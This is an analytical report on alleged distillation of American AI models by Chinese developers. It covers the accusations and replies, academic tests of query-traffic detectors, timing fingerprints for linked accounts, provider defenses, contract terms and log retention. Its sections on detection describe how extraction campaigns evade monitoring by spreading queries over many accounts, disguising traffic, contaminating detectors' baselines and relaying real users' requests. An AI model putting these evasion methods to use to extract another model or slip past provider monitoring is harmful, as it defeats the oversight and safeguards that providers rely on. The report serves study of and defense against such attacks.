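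Xian's argument refutes a strong version of the claim. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot must have pretrained most or all of it before July. But a developer could still fine-tune an almost finished model on new answers. Even with millions of exchanges, fine-tuning a student the size of V3 takes only days on a thousand H100s. A larger student would take longer, but a smaller set of answers might be enough.

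Fable was also available before 1 July. Reuters reported in June, in a story carried by AsiaOne, that the US Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June and Anthropic then disabled access worldwide. Moonshot could have had two periods in which to collect answers, although they would still have been a late addition to K3.

Anthropic's own report does not fit the accusation well. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the claim and said Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data. Two days later, Anthropic wrote that only one of its distillation cases had involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos models. The only attempt on Fable it describes is by Zhipu, which wanted Fable's cyber capabilities and gave up because of the model's safeguards. Anthropic's account of Moonshot concerns the Opus models. The agencies may have had another source, or Moonshot may have bought Fable's answers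 from someone whose accounts Anthropic never connected with it. If neither is true, Anthropic, which has the logs, and the agencies, which rely on its cooperation, disagree about one of the year's most prominent accusations.

### The replies

The press coverage contains few direct replies from the accused companies. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter. The Reuters story on the September report, as carried by ThePrint, includes no response from any of the accused companies. Xian's post concerned only Fable and did not deny that Moonshot had used other Claude models.

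The Chinese government answered more fully. On 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations had no evidence and ignored the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use, said American developers had extensively distilled Chinese models, accused the United States of trying to protect a monopoly, and threatened countermeasures (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). China's foreign ministry also rejected the advisory and credited the country's AI to technological self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

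The ministries are right that the public cannot inspect the evidence, but they do not address the alleged accounts, the forwarded conversations or the matches with staff. The point about American companies is fair with regard to the technique. It does not apply to the complaint about access, because Chinese developers publish many of their models for download, while Anthropic does not allow Chinese companies to use Claude.

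*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's February post met with scepticism because the company had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from shadow libraries. The complaint about consistency is reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether the three companies collected Claude's answers.

Some Chinese organisations' own publications are better evidence that they train on the outputs of American models. Reuters described several examples in its November 2026 story, carried by AsiaOne. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported in November 2024 that they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and made 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. An April 2025 Alibaba paper describes using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to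 write training material for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan reported training a small model on GPT-4o's plans for coordinating AI agents.

The developers described these cases openly, so the evidence for them doesn't depend on a provider's logs. The cases confirm that the practice exists, including at one of the accused companies, but they don't confirm the covert campaigns or their size. The Shanghai project also shows that people other than DeepSeek were collecting o1's answers in the autumn of 2024, when Microsoft reportedly noticed suspicious traffic on OpenAI's API.

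### Whether distillation closed the gap

Traffic counts fall well short of establishing the US agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. In the same AsiaOne story, two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it only one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters also notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

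SCSP is sympathetic to the accusations, but it warns that the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models does not show what caused it. On an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, SCSP's approximate readings put the best Chinese model 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 and 3 points behind in January 2025. The gap then widened to about 9 points by November 2025.

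The timing fits poorly with the agencies' account. They date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", but much of the gap had already closed by then, and it grew again during 2025, when they say several of the campaigns were under way. Earlier distillation could have gone undetected, and without distillation the gap might have grown further. But a large number of exchanges is not enough to show that distillation was the main cause of the convergence. The training experiments suggest that bought answers can add a lot to a strong base model, so distillation probably helped, but how much it helped the accused companies is unknown.

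### Detection before and after a release

The MiniMax case is the best example of early warning so far. Anthropic says it detected the campaign while it was still active, before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic could see which abilities MiniMax wanted and watch it switch to a newer teacher model. A government with that information would have had some idea of what MiniMax's next model would be good at, which it could not have learned from a count of the company's chips.

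The case has limits even if Anthropic's account is accurate. The post doesn't name the student model or say how long before the model's release Anthropic detected the distillation. A warning of three months would be far more useful than one of three days. Anthropic says it followed the process through to the model's launch, so detecting it evidently didn't prevent the release. By then MiniMax had allegedly completed 13 million exchanges, many times more than the published experiments needed for large gains in mathematics and coding.

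According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, Google's systems detected the campaign against Gemini even earlier, in real time, and protected the reasoning traces. Google did not say who was responsible, and may not have known. The Zhipu campaign may be another case of detection before a release. Anthropic writes that it identified a campaign for cyber capabilities "ahead of the release" of Zhipu's GLM 5.3, but this could mean that only the campaign, and not its identification, came before the release.

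In other cases, the public learned of the traffic much later. Anthropic dates Xiaomi's campaign to March and April but did not disclose it until September. It also published the Moonshot figures in September, about eight weeks after K3 came out. Anthropic may have acted privately long before, since it says it disrupted all the campaigns, but a government or rival that relied on its public reports would have had no advance warning.

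The two disclosures about Alibaba are the most troubling. Anthropic wrote to the senators only five days after the end of the period its letter described. It later counted 151 million exchanges between May and July. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the letter took place after 1 May, they make up less than a fifth of that total. One possibility is that more than 120 million exchanges took place after 5 June, when Anthropic already knew about the campaign. Anthropic says that when it banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. The other possibility is that the letter's count missed much of the traffic in the weeks it covered, and Anthropic found it only later. If so, Anthropic badly underestimated the campaign's size even though it was actively investigating and had already named the company behind it.

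## Tests of detectors that read query traffic

Anthropic's two counts of Alibaba's traffic differ widely, so it is unclear how much of a campaign a provider can find in its own logs. Providers don't publish the details of their detectors, so most of the public evidence comes from researchers who build detectors and test them on public collections of queries. The researchers add the distiller's queries themselves, so they know which ones a detector should find.

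### How a detector decides

Security researchers usually call copying a model through its API "model extraction". An extraction detector learns from past queries what normal traffic looks like, then flags a new sample if its distance from normal exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more distillers but flags more innocent customers. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate, the share of innocent accounts or traffic samples that the detector flags.

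Juuti and colleagues published PRADA, an early detector of this kind, in 2019. For each image a user sent to an image classifier, it measured the distance to the most similar image that user had already sent. These distances roughly followed a bell curve for ordinary users but not for the attacks of the time. Juuti and colleagues reported that PRADA caught every attack without a false alarm.

PRADA doesn't work on text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, applied it to queries for language models. It flagged 49.0% of the attackers' query streams and 51.6% of the innocent users', which is no better than chance. SEAT, a 2021 detector that looks for accounts sending many similar pictures, flagged 15.0% of attackers and 14.3% of innocent users.

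### Windows of mixed traffic

Liu and colleagues propose judging queries in batches, or windows, of 1,500, which may come from one account or from many. Their detector converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for queries with similar meanings. It then compares the window with a batch of normal queries, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

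$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are queries from the window, $y$ and $y'$ are normal queries, $k$ measures how similar two queries are, and a bar denotes the average over all pairs. The queries in an ordinary window resemble normal traffic about as much as they resemble one another, so the result is close to zero. The result rises if someone is working through a narrow set of questions, because the queries then resemble one another more.

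To set the threshold, the researchers compared 1,000 pairs of normal batches and took the value that 95% of the pairs stayed below. This requires no examples of attacks. The detector flagged only 0.3% of innocent windows, rather than the expected 5% or so, probably because it averages each window's score over 20 normal batches. With a single batch, it flagged 5.3%.

The test used 14 combinations of attack and normal queries. The attack queries came from four published methods: one generates medical questions, one puts reading-comprehension questions into a fixed template, and two build queries from Wikipedia text to copy models that do narrow tasks, such as judging film reviews. The normal queries were real medical questions to a chatbot, the original reading-comprehension questions, film reviews, news items and similar texts. The researchers also adapted older detectors to the same windows,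 including Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far each query lies from the centre of normal traffic.

| Detector | Innocent windows flagged | Caught when 5% of the window is attack queries | 10% | 25% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100.0% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100.0% |
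| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

These are excellent results for such a simple method, but the test was easy in some respects. Each kind of normal traffic came from a single source, while a real provider's customers ask about many subjects. None of the four attacks collects the long reasoning or agentic coding that providers say distillers want. And when an attack puts ordinary questions in a template, the detector may be recognising the template, though any company's software might also send templated questions.

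Detection also depends on window size. On a subset of the data, the detector caught 74.4% of windows in which 5% of queries were attacks when each window held 1,500 queries, but only 1.2% when each held 100. A provider therefore can't rely on this detector to judge a customer's first 100 queries.

The test would also be harder to use on a large provider's traffic. A provider handling 100 million exchanges a day would fill about 67,000 windows, and a false positive rate of 0.3% would produce about 200 false alarms daily. Alibaba's busiest day, with nearly 3 million exchanges, would be only 3% of that traffic, a smaller share than any tested. Sorting traffic by customer before applying the test would work better, but distillers spread their queries over many accounts to prevent this.

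The method also needs a clean record of normal traffic. When attack queries made up 5% of that record, the detector flagged 62.7% of windows with no attack queries and almost none of the windows with 5% attack queries. A provider's record may contain such queries, because the US agencies date the campaigns back to at least late 2024 and a provider can remove only the attack traffic it has recognised.

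### Real weeks of traffic

Liu and colleagues drew their normal windows at random from fixed collections, so normal traffic never changed during the test. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested MMD on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, keeping the weeks in order and treating each network address as an account. Khilar set the threshold for a false alarm rate of 1%, but the actual rate was 11.6%. The detector caught 60% of campaigns that used questions from a mathematics dataset.

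MMD did worse because real users don't behave independently. Students with the same deadline ask about the same problems, and a company's scripts send the same template from several accounts. Khilar argues that a detector can pick out a campaign only if the campaign's accounts look more unusual, as a group, than any innocent group active that week. A provider can measure this threshold without having seen a campaign, but the threshold changes over time. By one measure, coordination among ordinary users roughly doubled between two periods of the same collection.

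Khilar assumes that the provider has failed to link the accounts through payments, devices or network addresses, and can see only their queries. Each simulated campaign used 50 accounts, none of which sent more queries than a typical user. Khilar developed several detectors on earlier weeks of traffic, then ran them once, unchanged, on 17 later weeks. The three main detectors, which look for groups of accounts that share unusual topics, caught the mathematics campaigns in 86% to 100% of the later weeks, with false alarms a little under 2% of the time. In the earlier weeks, detectors that judged each account separately had caught essentially none.

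However, those campaigns made up a large part of the traffic. The 50 accounts were 14% to 50% of all the accounts the detectors examined, but they would be 0.05% at a provider with 100,000 active accounts. When the share fell to 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that could catch campaigns while keeping false alarms rare. Even at the higher shares, the detectors rarely caught broad collections of general instructions, like the one used to train Alpaca.

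Distillers can also adapt: in Khilar's tests, detection fell, sometimes to zero, when they disguised a campaign as ordinary use or contaminated the history from which a detector learns. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly relayed real users' requests. Such campaigns may be impossible to recognise from the text, though Khilar didn't simulate any.

In one experiment, a small student model that lacked skill in mathematics gained at most 42% as much from campaigns that had escaped every detector as from an undisguised campaign. But another student, which already had most of the skill, gained as much from 100 questions as from 900, so its developer would have lost nothing by staying inconspicuous. This fits the results of LIMO and s1, in which a strong base model needed about a thousand examples.

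Khilar, an independent researcher, worked with consumer chats, which differ from API traffic, and used very small student models in the capability experiments. But Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments and published them all, including the 74 that failed. The negative result at small shares deserves particular weight because Khilar was trying to make the detectors work.

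### Looking for common control

Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, uses only the times when each request arrived and when the model finished answering it. A single program that distributes queries among many accounts leaves a pattern in these times, regardless of what the queries contain.

Suppose eight processes share 40 accounts, and each waits for an answer before sending its next query. Individual accounts go from busy to idle and back, but the number of requests in progress stays close to eight. Forty independent customers would produce a total that varies much more. Khilar measures this with the ratio

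$$R = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(\sum_i X_i\right)}{\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(X_i)}$$

where $X_i$ is the number of requests in progress on account $i$ at a given moment and Var is the variance over time. Independent accounts give a ratio of about 1. Accounts that take turns give a lower ratio, because one becomes busy as another becomes idle. If two accounts alternated perfectly, their total would never change and $R$ would be 0.

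The method works best for extending an existing investigation. Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, it ranked the rest against unrelated accounts within 20 minutes, with an AUC between 0.92 and 1.00 for several common ways of distributing queries. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks above a randomly chosen innocent one. The tests included a purpose-built server with 742 accounts and recorded traffic from Chutes, a commercial hosting service, with between 1,611 and 3,069 accounts.

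Even with an AUC of 0.92, about 240 of 3,000 innocent accounts would rank above the average campaign account, so a provider would still have many accounts to rule out. The provider must also have already found the first fifth of the campaign's accounts by some other means. Khilar searched the commercial traffic for one common pattern without starting from known accounts, but the search failed. Some ways of organising a campaign leave no timing pattern.

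A text detector might supply the starting accounts. In Khilar's earlier study, when one detector raised an alarm, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. Such a list is too incomplete for a mass ban but useful for starting a search. When Khilar gave a text-based method 30% of a campaign's accounts, it recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign's accounts, although the method was also given the campaign's size, which made the task easier.

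The provider can also add random delays of a fraction of a second to the ends of some answers on one account and check whether the next request on another account arrives correspondingly late. If it does, the same process is probably using both accounts. Because the provider randomized the delays, it can calculate exactly how often chance would produce such a result, without assuming anything about normal traffic.

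None of this reveals the accounts' purpose. In the Chutes traffic, the timing method found two groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, whose members had sent almost identical numbers of requests. Khilar's classifier labelled them as relays, but the timing could not show whether anyone was using them for distillation. Khilar also included a legitimate company that spread its work over ten of its own accounts, and its timing looked just like a campaign's.

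### Customers who look like distillers

Evaluation is the hardest legitimate use to tell apart from distillation. A company choosing between models sends thousands of difficult questions to each and saves the answers, as a distiller would. Khilar simulated an innocent team running a standard mathematics test from ten accounts. The three main detectors flagged the team in 87%, 100% and 97% of weeks, and the distillation campaigns in 86%, 100% and 97%.

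Queries that generate synthetic data for permitted purposes are just as hard to classify. A bank might ask a model for 50,000 invented customer complaints, each labeled with the correct department, and use them to train a small program that sorts its mail. The queries would be repetitive, narrow in subject and plainly meant for training, but they might break no rule, since OpenAI has sold a service for fine-tuning small models on a larger model's answers. The provider may not be able to tell from the query text whether the customer is training a mail sorter or a competing chatbot.

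Bulk document processing shares fewer features with distillation. If an insurer sends 200,000 claim forms with the same instruction, the high volume and fixed template could trigger a simple detector. But each query contains a real document, and the answer is usually a short summary or a few extracted fields. A person reading a sample would soon recognise the kind of business, if the provider has kept the text and lets its staff read it.

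Better statistics can't remove the overlap where the innocent and the guilty really do send the same queries. Suppose some innocent group behaves exactly like a campaign in a share $\pi$ of weeks, and a detector catches a share $\beta$ of campaigns. It must then raise a false alarm in the same share $\beta$ of those innocent weeks, so its overall false alarm rate is at least $\pi\beta$. If the provider will tolerate a rate of at most $\alpha$, then

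$$\beta \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

If a large evaluation of this kind happens in one week out of five and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, no detector that relies on the same information can catch more than 5% of such campaigns. To catch more, the provider needs some other fact that distinguishes the campaigns from the evaluations, such as who the customer is.

### How many flags are right

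A detector can have impressive rates and still be wrong most of the time, because distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts and 1,000 of them distil. A detector that catches 95% of distillers and wrongly flags 1% of innocent accounts produces 950 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. In general, if $p$ is the share of accounts that distil, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

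$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f} = \frac{950}{950 + 9{,}990} \approx 9\%$$

Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change this. Reducing false positives helps far more, as does evidence of another kind. Suppose 80% of distilling accounts show some suspicious metadata, such as a payment card shared with a banned account, while only 2% of innocent accounts do. The provider could then act only on accounts with both signs:

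| What the provider requires | Distillers flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector with 1% false positives | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Detector with 0.1% false positives | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 1% detector and metadata, independent of each other | 760 | 200 | 79% |
| 1% detector and metadata, where 20% of the innocent accounts it flags also show the metadata sign | 760 | 1,998 | 28% |

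The last two rows differ only in whether the query and metadata checks wrongly flag the same customers. A programmer in an unsupported country who runs evaluations through a reseller may have both unusual queries and a suspicious payment card, and so would many others like them. Adding metadata also reduces detection, since 190 of the 950 distillers no longer meet the requirement.

Linking accounts can also reduce the share of investigations that target innocent users. Suppose the 1,000 distilling accounts belong to ten campaigns of 100 accounts each, and the provider can see which accounts belong together. It investigates a group of 100 only if the detector flags at least ten members. If false alarms occur at random, an innocent group will have one on average, and the chance of ten or more is below one in ten million. Nearly every group the provider investigates will then be a real campaign.

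But false alarms tend to cluster. If 50 innocent businesses each run an evaluation or a bulk job from 100 accounts, the detector may flag all 5,000 accounts, about half of the false alarms in the example. The provider would then investigate 60 groups, of which ten, or 17%, are distillers. This is still a great improvement in practice, because investigators can ask 60 organisations what they are doing, which they couldn't feasibly do for 10,940 separate accounts.

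However, if a provider links accounts wrongly, a mistake about one account can spread to many. This would happen if a provider treated the mixed proxy network that Anthropic described in February as a single distiller.

The accuracy a flag needs depends on what the provider does with it. In September, Anthropic said it can ask suspicious users to verify their identity and ban those who fail. Verification takes an honest customer a few minutes, so a provider can require it even when most flags are wrong. A public accusation against a named company needs much better evidence.

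### Detection in service

Anthropic published its first results from live detection in October 2026. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the amount of data harvested by distillers by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company on a narrower measure, the number of reasoning tokens extracted, which is "10 to 100 times lower" than before. That measure would not include data taken by a developer who collects only final answers.

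Neither figure is a detection rate, and much of the reduction may come from prevention. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the post, describes three layers of defence. The first limits access to Claude's reasoning, partly by stopping new API accounts from editing the conversation around it. The second is a classifier that blocks attempts to extract the reasoning. The third makes repeated attempts harder and more expensive, through tighter usage limits and charges for blocked requests. The first layer can reduce extraction without identifying anyone. Anthropic also can't count data taken by distillers it hasn't noticed, so the measured total would also fall if some distillers had moved to a route Anthropic doesn't monitor.

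These defenses also burden honest customers. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page about the first layer, says that editing earlier parts of a conversation also has legitimate uses. With its newest models, Anthropic applies the restriction to every API account. A provider can restrict everyone in this way when innocent and hostile customers do the same thing, instead of trying to tell them apart. 许 adds that some developers have had to update their software, that the classifier occasionally blocks legitimate requests, and that Anthropic says turning distillers away has cost it meaningful revenue.

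The most useful number to compare with the laboratory results is a false positive rate below 0.1%, but sources differ on what it measures. 许 applies it to the classifier that blocks extraction attempts, while Khilar applies it to the banning of distillation accounts. If it applies to accounts, about half of the flags would be right in the example above, with one distiller per thousand accounts and a 95% detection rate. If it applies to requests, a rate just under 0.1% would mean almost 100,000 wrongly blocked out of 100 million exchanges a day, though few customers would lose an account over one blocked request.

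The classifier works in two stages, according to 许. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains the advantage of this design in its filters for harmful content. A low-compute first stage screens every exchange and sends only those it flags to a slower, more accurate second stage. More false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because customers never see most of them.

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes a similar combination of safeguards, detection and enforcement. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), OpenAI now bans whole networks of connected accounts, totaling thousands or tens of thousands of accounts a week. Ban counts reflect effort more than accuracy. If the provider in the worked example banned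 every flagged account, it would ban nearly 11,000, more than nine tenths of them by mistake.

Real providers probably do better than that, because they can use methods that the academic tests leave out. They can combine query text with payment details, devices and network addresses, read the answers as well as the questions, follow an account for months and demand identification. But they can't measure what they miss as exactly as a researcher who inserted the campaign, because they learn of a missed campaign only if something else reveals it.

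### What leaves before the alarm

Even an early alarm may come too late to prevent much of a transfer. In Khilar's tests, campaigns sent about 1,640 queries a week, and the best detectors usually caught an undisguised campaign at the end of its first week. By then, the small student model that lacked mathematical skill would already have gained 8.8 points on a mathematics test, more than half of the 15.9 points it gained with 10,000 queries.

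A ban within two hours is much faster, but its effect depends on how many accounts the distiller can obtain. On Alibaba's busiest day, each account averaged about 850 exchanges, or roughly 70 in two hours. If a provider banned 20,000 such accounts after two hours each, the distiller would still have received about 1.4 million answers. It would also have had to keep buying new accounts, which makes the data more expensive. According to 新智元, OpenAI says it aims to leave distillers with less data, at higher cost and lower speed.

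## What providers forbid, what they record and what they never see

A provider that bans an account for distillation is enforcing a contract. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all limit which models customers may train on the answers they buy. Their contracts also affect how long a provider keeps those answers and whom it may show them to. Both matter to an investigator. For example, a detector that reads query text cannot work once the provider has deleted the text.

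### The ban on competing models

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individuals who use ChatGPT, while API customers accept a separate business agreement. The summary below uses the wording of the business agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page on a website that tracks companies' terms, dates the current version to 1 January 2026.

Anthropic's API customers accept its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which took effect on 17 June 2025 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. Google's ban appears in the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) and in a 2025 version, and ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* lists it among the 2026 restrictions.

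| Contract | What customers may not do | Stated exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, individuals (January 2026) | Use output to develop models that compete with OpenAI; extract output by program | None |
| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025) | Use output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services | Models that classify or organise data, if the customer doesn't distribute or sell them; fine-tuning through OpenAI's own service |
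| Anthropic, businesses (June 2025) | Build a competing product or service, including by training competing AI models; help anyone else do so | Whatever Anthropic expressly approves |
| Google, Gemini API (May 2024) | Develop models that compete with the Gemini API or Google AI Studio; extract or replicate the underlying models | None |

According to ConductAtlas' *Google Terms of Service*, Google's general terms forbid using the company's AI-generated content to develop machine-learning models, whether or not those models compete with Google's, and don't define precisely which content this covers.

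None of the three companies defines a competing model in the contracts in the table. The closest thing to a definition is on Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, where the company lets customers train tools for jobs such as judging sentiment, sorting content and summarising text, but forbids general-purpose chatbots and models for open-ended writing. The page is hard to apply consistently. Anthropic first writes that customers may not train AI models without its written permission, then lists models they may train. It also forbids using Claude's answers as "training targets", although a sentiment classifier trained on Claude's labels uses them that way.

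Anthropic's help page seems to allow the bank to train a mail sorter on 50,000 invented complaints. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also allows it, as long as the bank keeps the sorter to itself. If the bank sells the sorter to other banks, that exception no longer applies, and whether the training is allowed depends on whether a mail sorter competes with OpenAI. Google's general terms may forbid the training outright.

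Developers who publish their models' weights often permit distillation. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, one of the least restrictive software licences, and expressly allows users to distil it to train other models. OpenAI's downloadable GPT-oss models carry a similarly permissive licence. Since version 3.1, Meta has let users improve other models with Llama's output, provided that the name of any such model they release begins with "Llama".

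### Competition and danger

Anti-distillation clauses protect the provider's business, so they don't distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Suppose a military contractor buys answers to train a small model that sorts intercepted messages by urgency, and uses it only in-house. The model doesn't compete with ChatGPT, and it seems to fit OpenAI's exception for classifiers. Now suppose volunteers use answers to train a free chatbot for speakers of a minority language. Anthropic forbids this because the chatbot is general-purpose. If governments had agreed to restrict military adaptations, the clauses would still prohibit the volunteers' chatbot but not the contractor's model.

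Providers have separate usage policies that restrict harmful activities, and the contractor might break one. But a provider can enforce such a policy only if it learns the purpose of the work. In two case studies in Anthropic's September report, neither about distillation, researchers had used Claude in work on toxins that could lead to new medicines or to weapons. Anthropic says its biological filter let most of the work through by design, because the filter is meant to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 for using Claude from unsupported regions, rather than for the toxin work itself.

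Breaking a provider's terms is poor evidence of breaking an arms-control or safety agreement. A provider's list of banned distillers would include many harmless projects and might omit the few that a government most wanted to find.

### Whether a court would enforce the terms

Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that a court might well refuse to enforce these clauses. Their argument begins with copyright, which normally lets the owner of a work forbid copying, or license it on conditions. They think copyright largely doesn't protect a model's weights or output, so the provider may own nothing it can license.

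The contracts are consistent with this doubt. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that the customer owns the output, and they transfer to the customer whatever rights they have in it, "if any". Anthropic makes the transfer conditional on the customer's compliance with the terms, but this condition has no effect if Anthropic had no rights to transfer.

A provider could still sue for breach of contract, since a promise can bind a customer even if nobody owns the text. Henderson and Lemley also see an obstacle here in US federal copyright law, which can override a state-law claim that would give someone control over copying where Congress chose not to. In May 2024, a federal judge in California used this reasoning in dismissing claims by X, formerly Twitter, against Bright Data, a company that collected and sold public posts. However, in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced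 a licence that restricted the use of telephone listings, even though copyright did not protect them.

Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competing models to be harder to enforce in court than bans on harmful use, because courts have more reasons to distrust a promise not to compete. They also think laws against hacking and breaking digital locks offer providers limited help.

That last point applies less to the campaigns reported in 2026 than to an ordinary customer who breaks the terms. Anthropic says distillers' accounts rely on false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys. Fraud and theft are unlawful no matter who owns the output, but a provider would have to show that the student model's developer, and not just its reseller, was responsible.

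The contracts limit the damages a provider could win. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Under that cap, a developer that spent $64,000 on 6.4 billion tokens would owe at most $64,000, even if the resulting model were worth far more. The cap applies only as far as the law allows, so a court might refuse to apply it to deliberate fraud. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement protects OpenAI better because it lifts the cap for wilful misconduct and allows claims for lost profits when a customer breaks the usage restrictions.

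A court order to stop distillation may be more useful to a provider than damages, and both companies' contracts allow them to seek one. The contracts require private arbitration for most other disputes, one reason public rulings are likely to be rare. In 2024, Henderson and Lemley reported that no model developer had gone beyond suspending accounts to seek damages or a court order under such terms. The responses to distillation that Anthropic listed in September 2026 were also practical: bans, blocked requests, identity checks and changes to its models.

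In a June letter about Alibaba, Anthropic urged lawmakers to penalise Chinese developers and noted that Alibaba has shares listed in New York, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). Uren doubts that much will follow. The US government had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist in June, but held back to avoid worsening relations with China.

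### How long the text survives

In 2025, OpenAI's standard practice was to delete the text of API exchanges after 30 days unless legally required to keep it. OpenAI's business agreement from that year also requires it to delete a customer's content within 30 days of the contract's end, except for "abusive" content, defined as queries or answers that violate the restrictions on use. OpenAI can therefore keep the evidence of a distillation campaign indefinitely if it recognises the campaign before deleting the text.

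A court can also extend retention. In May 2025, the judge handling pretrial matters in The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary API traffic for several months but exempted customers with a zero-retention agreement, under which the provider keeps no text after returning the answer.

Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reasons to want zero retention. A provider can still screen their exchanges as they pass through, but it can't re-examine them later with a better detector or show anyone what they contained. Anthropic lists abuse of zero retention among the ways researchers at institutions linked to hostile states have evaded its controls. It argues that providing advanced biological capabilities safely requires at least "the rudimentary observability provided by data retention".

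Anthropic has already limited the choice for its strongest models. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, a help page for the company's cloud customers, says that Google keeps prompts and answers for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for up to 30 days, and that customers must agree to share them with Anthropic.

Consumer accounts can leave a much longer record. In 2025, Anthropic began keeping chats for five years if the user let it train on them, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). The change applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans but not to commercial contracts. The longer record could matter because the NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese developers have bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among their staff. But a distiller has little reason to let Anthropic train on its chats.

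Thirty days is short compared with the time it takes to realise what a campaign was for. Microsoft's researchers reportedly noticed suspicious traffic on OpenAI's API in autumn 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On a 30-day schedule, OpenAI would by then have deleted all text from before 21 December, except what it had already set aside. Microsoft's notice may have prompted OpenAI to save the relevant exchanges. Without such a notice, they would have been deleted before R1's release gave anyone a reason to read them.

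Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes a separate set of logs that belong to the customer. Google now turns them on by default for new projects that use its main API for generating content, and deletes them after 55 days unless the customer changes the setting. A developer accused of distilling Gemini could use these logs in its defence, but an investigator can't count on finding them because the customer can turn logging off at any time.

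Even when a provider still has the text, it may not be allowed to share it. OpenAI and Anthropic both treat customers' queries and answers as the customers' confidential information. They can disclose it when the law requires, and OpenAI also reserves the right to share information about abusive content after it has suspended an account. Neither exception would let a provider voluntarily give an outside inspector access to its whole log.

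### What metadata can still show

Providers can keep metadata after deleting the text. In its 2024 API terms, Google lists the number of tokens in each prompt and answer, billing history, network addresses, device identifiers, authentication details and safety filter triggers. It handles this information under different privacy rules from the prompts.

These records are enough to count exchanges, date them and link accounts. Khilar's timing method, which identifies accounts run by the same program, needs no text at all. The purpose of the traffic is much harder to recover:

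| What an investigator wants to know | With text and metadata | With metadata only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many exchanges there were, and when | Yes | Yes |
| Whether accounts share a payment card or device | Yes | Yes |
| Whether one program runs several accounts | Often | Often |
| Which abilities the customer was collecting | Usually | No |
| Whether the customer wanted training answers, grades or ordinary work | Often | A guess from token counts |
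| Whether the answers match a student developer's training files | Yes, if both sides have kept them | No |

Token counts give some idea of what a customer was doing. A distiller that sends questions of 200 tokens and receives answers of 8,000 would be easy to tell from an insurer that sends forms of 3,000 tokens and receives summaries of 150. But a company that tests models on hard mathematics would have the same counts as the distiller, and a developer that uses the teacher as a grader would resemble the insurer, because it sends long drafts and gets back a score.

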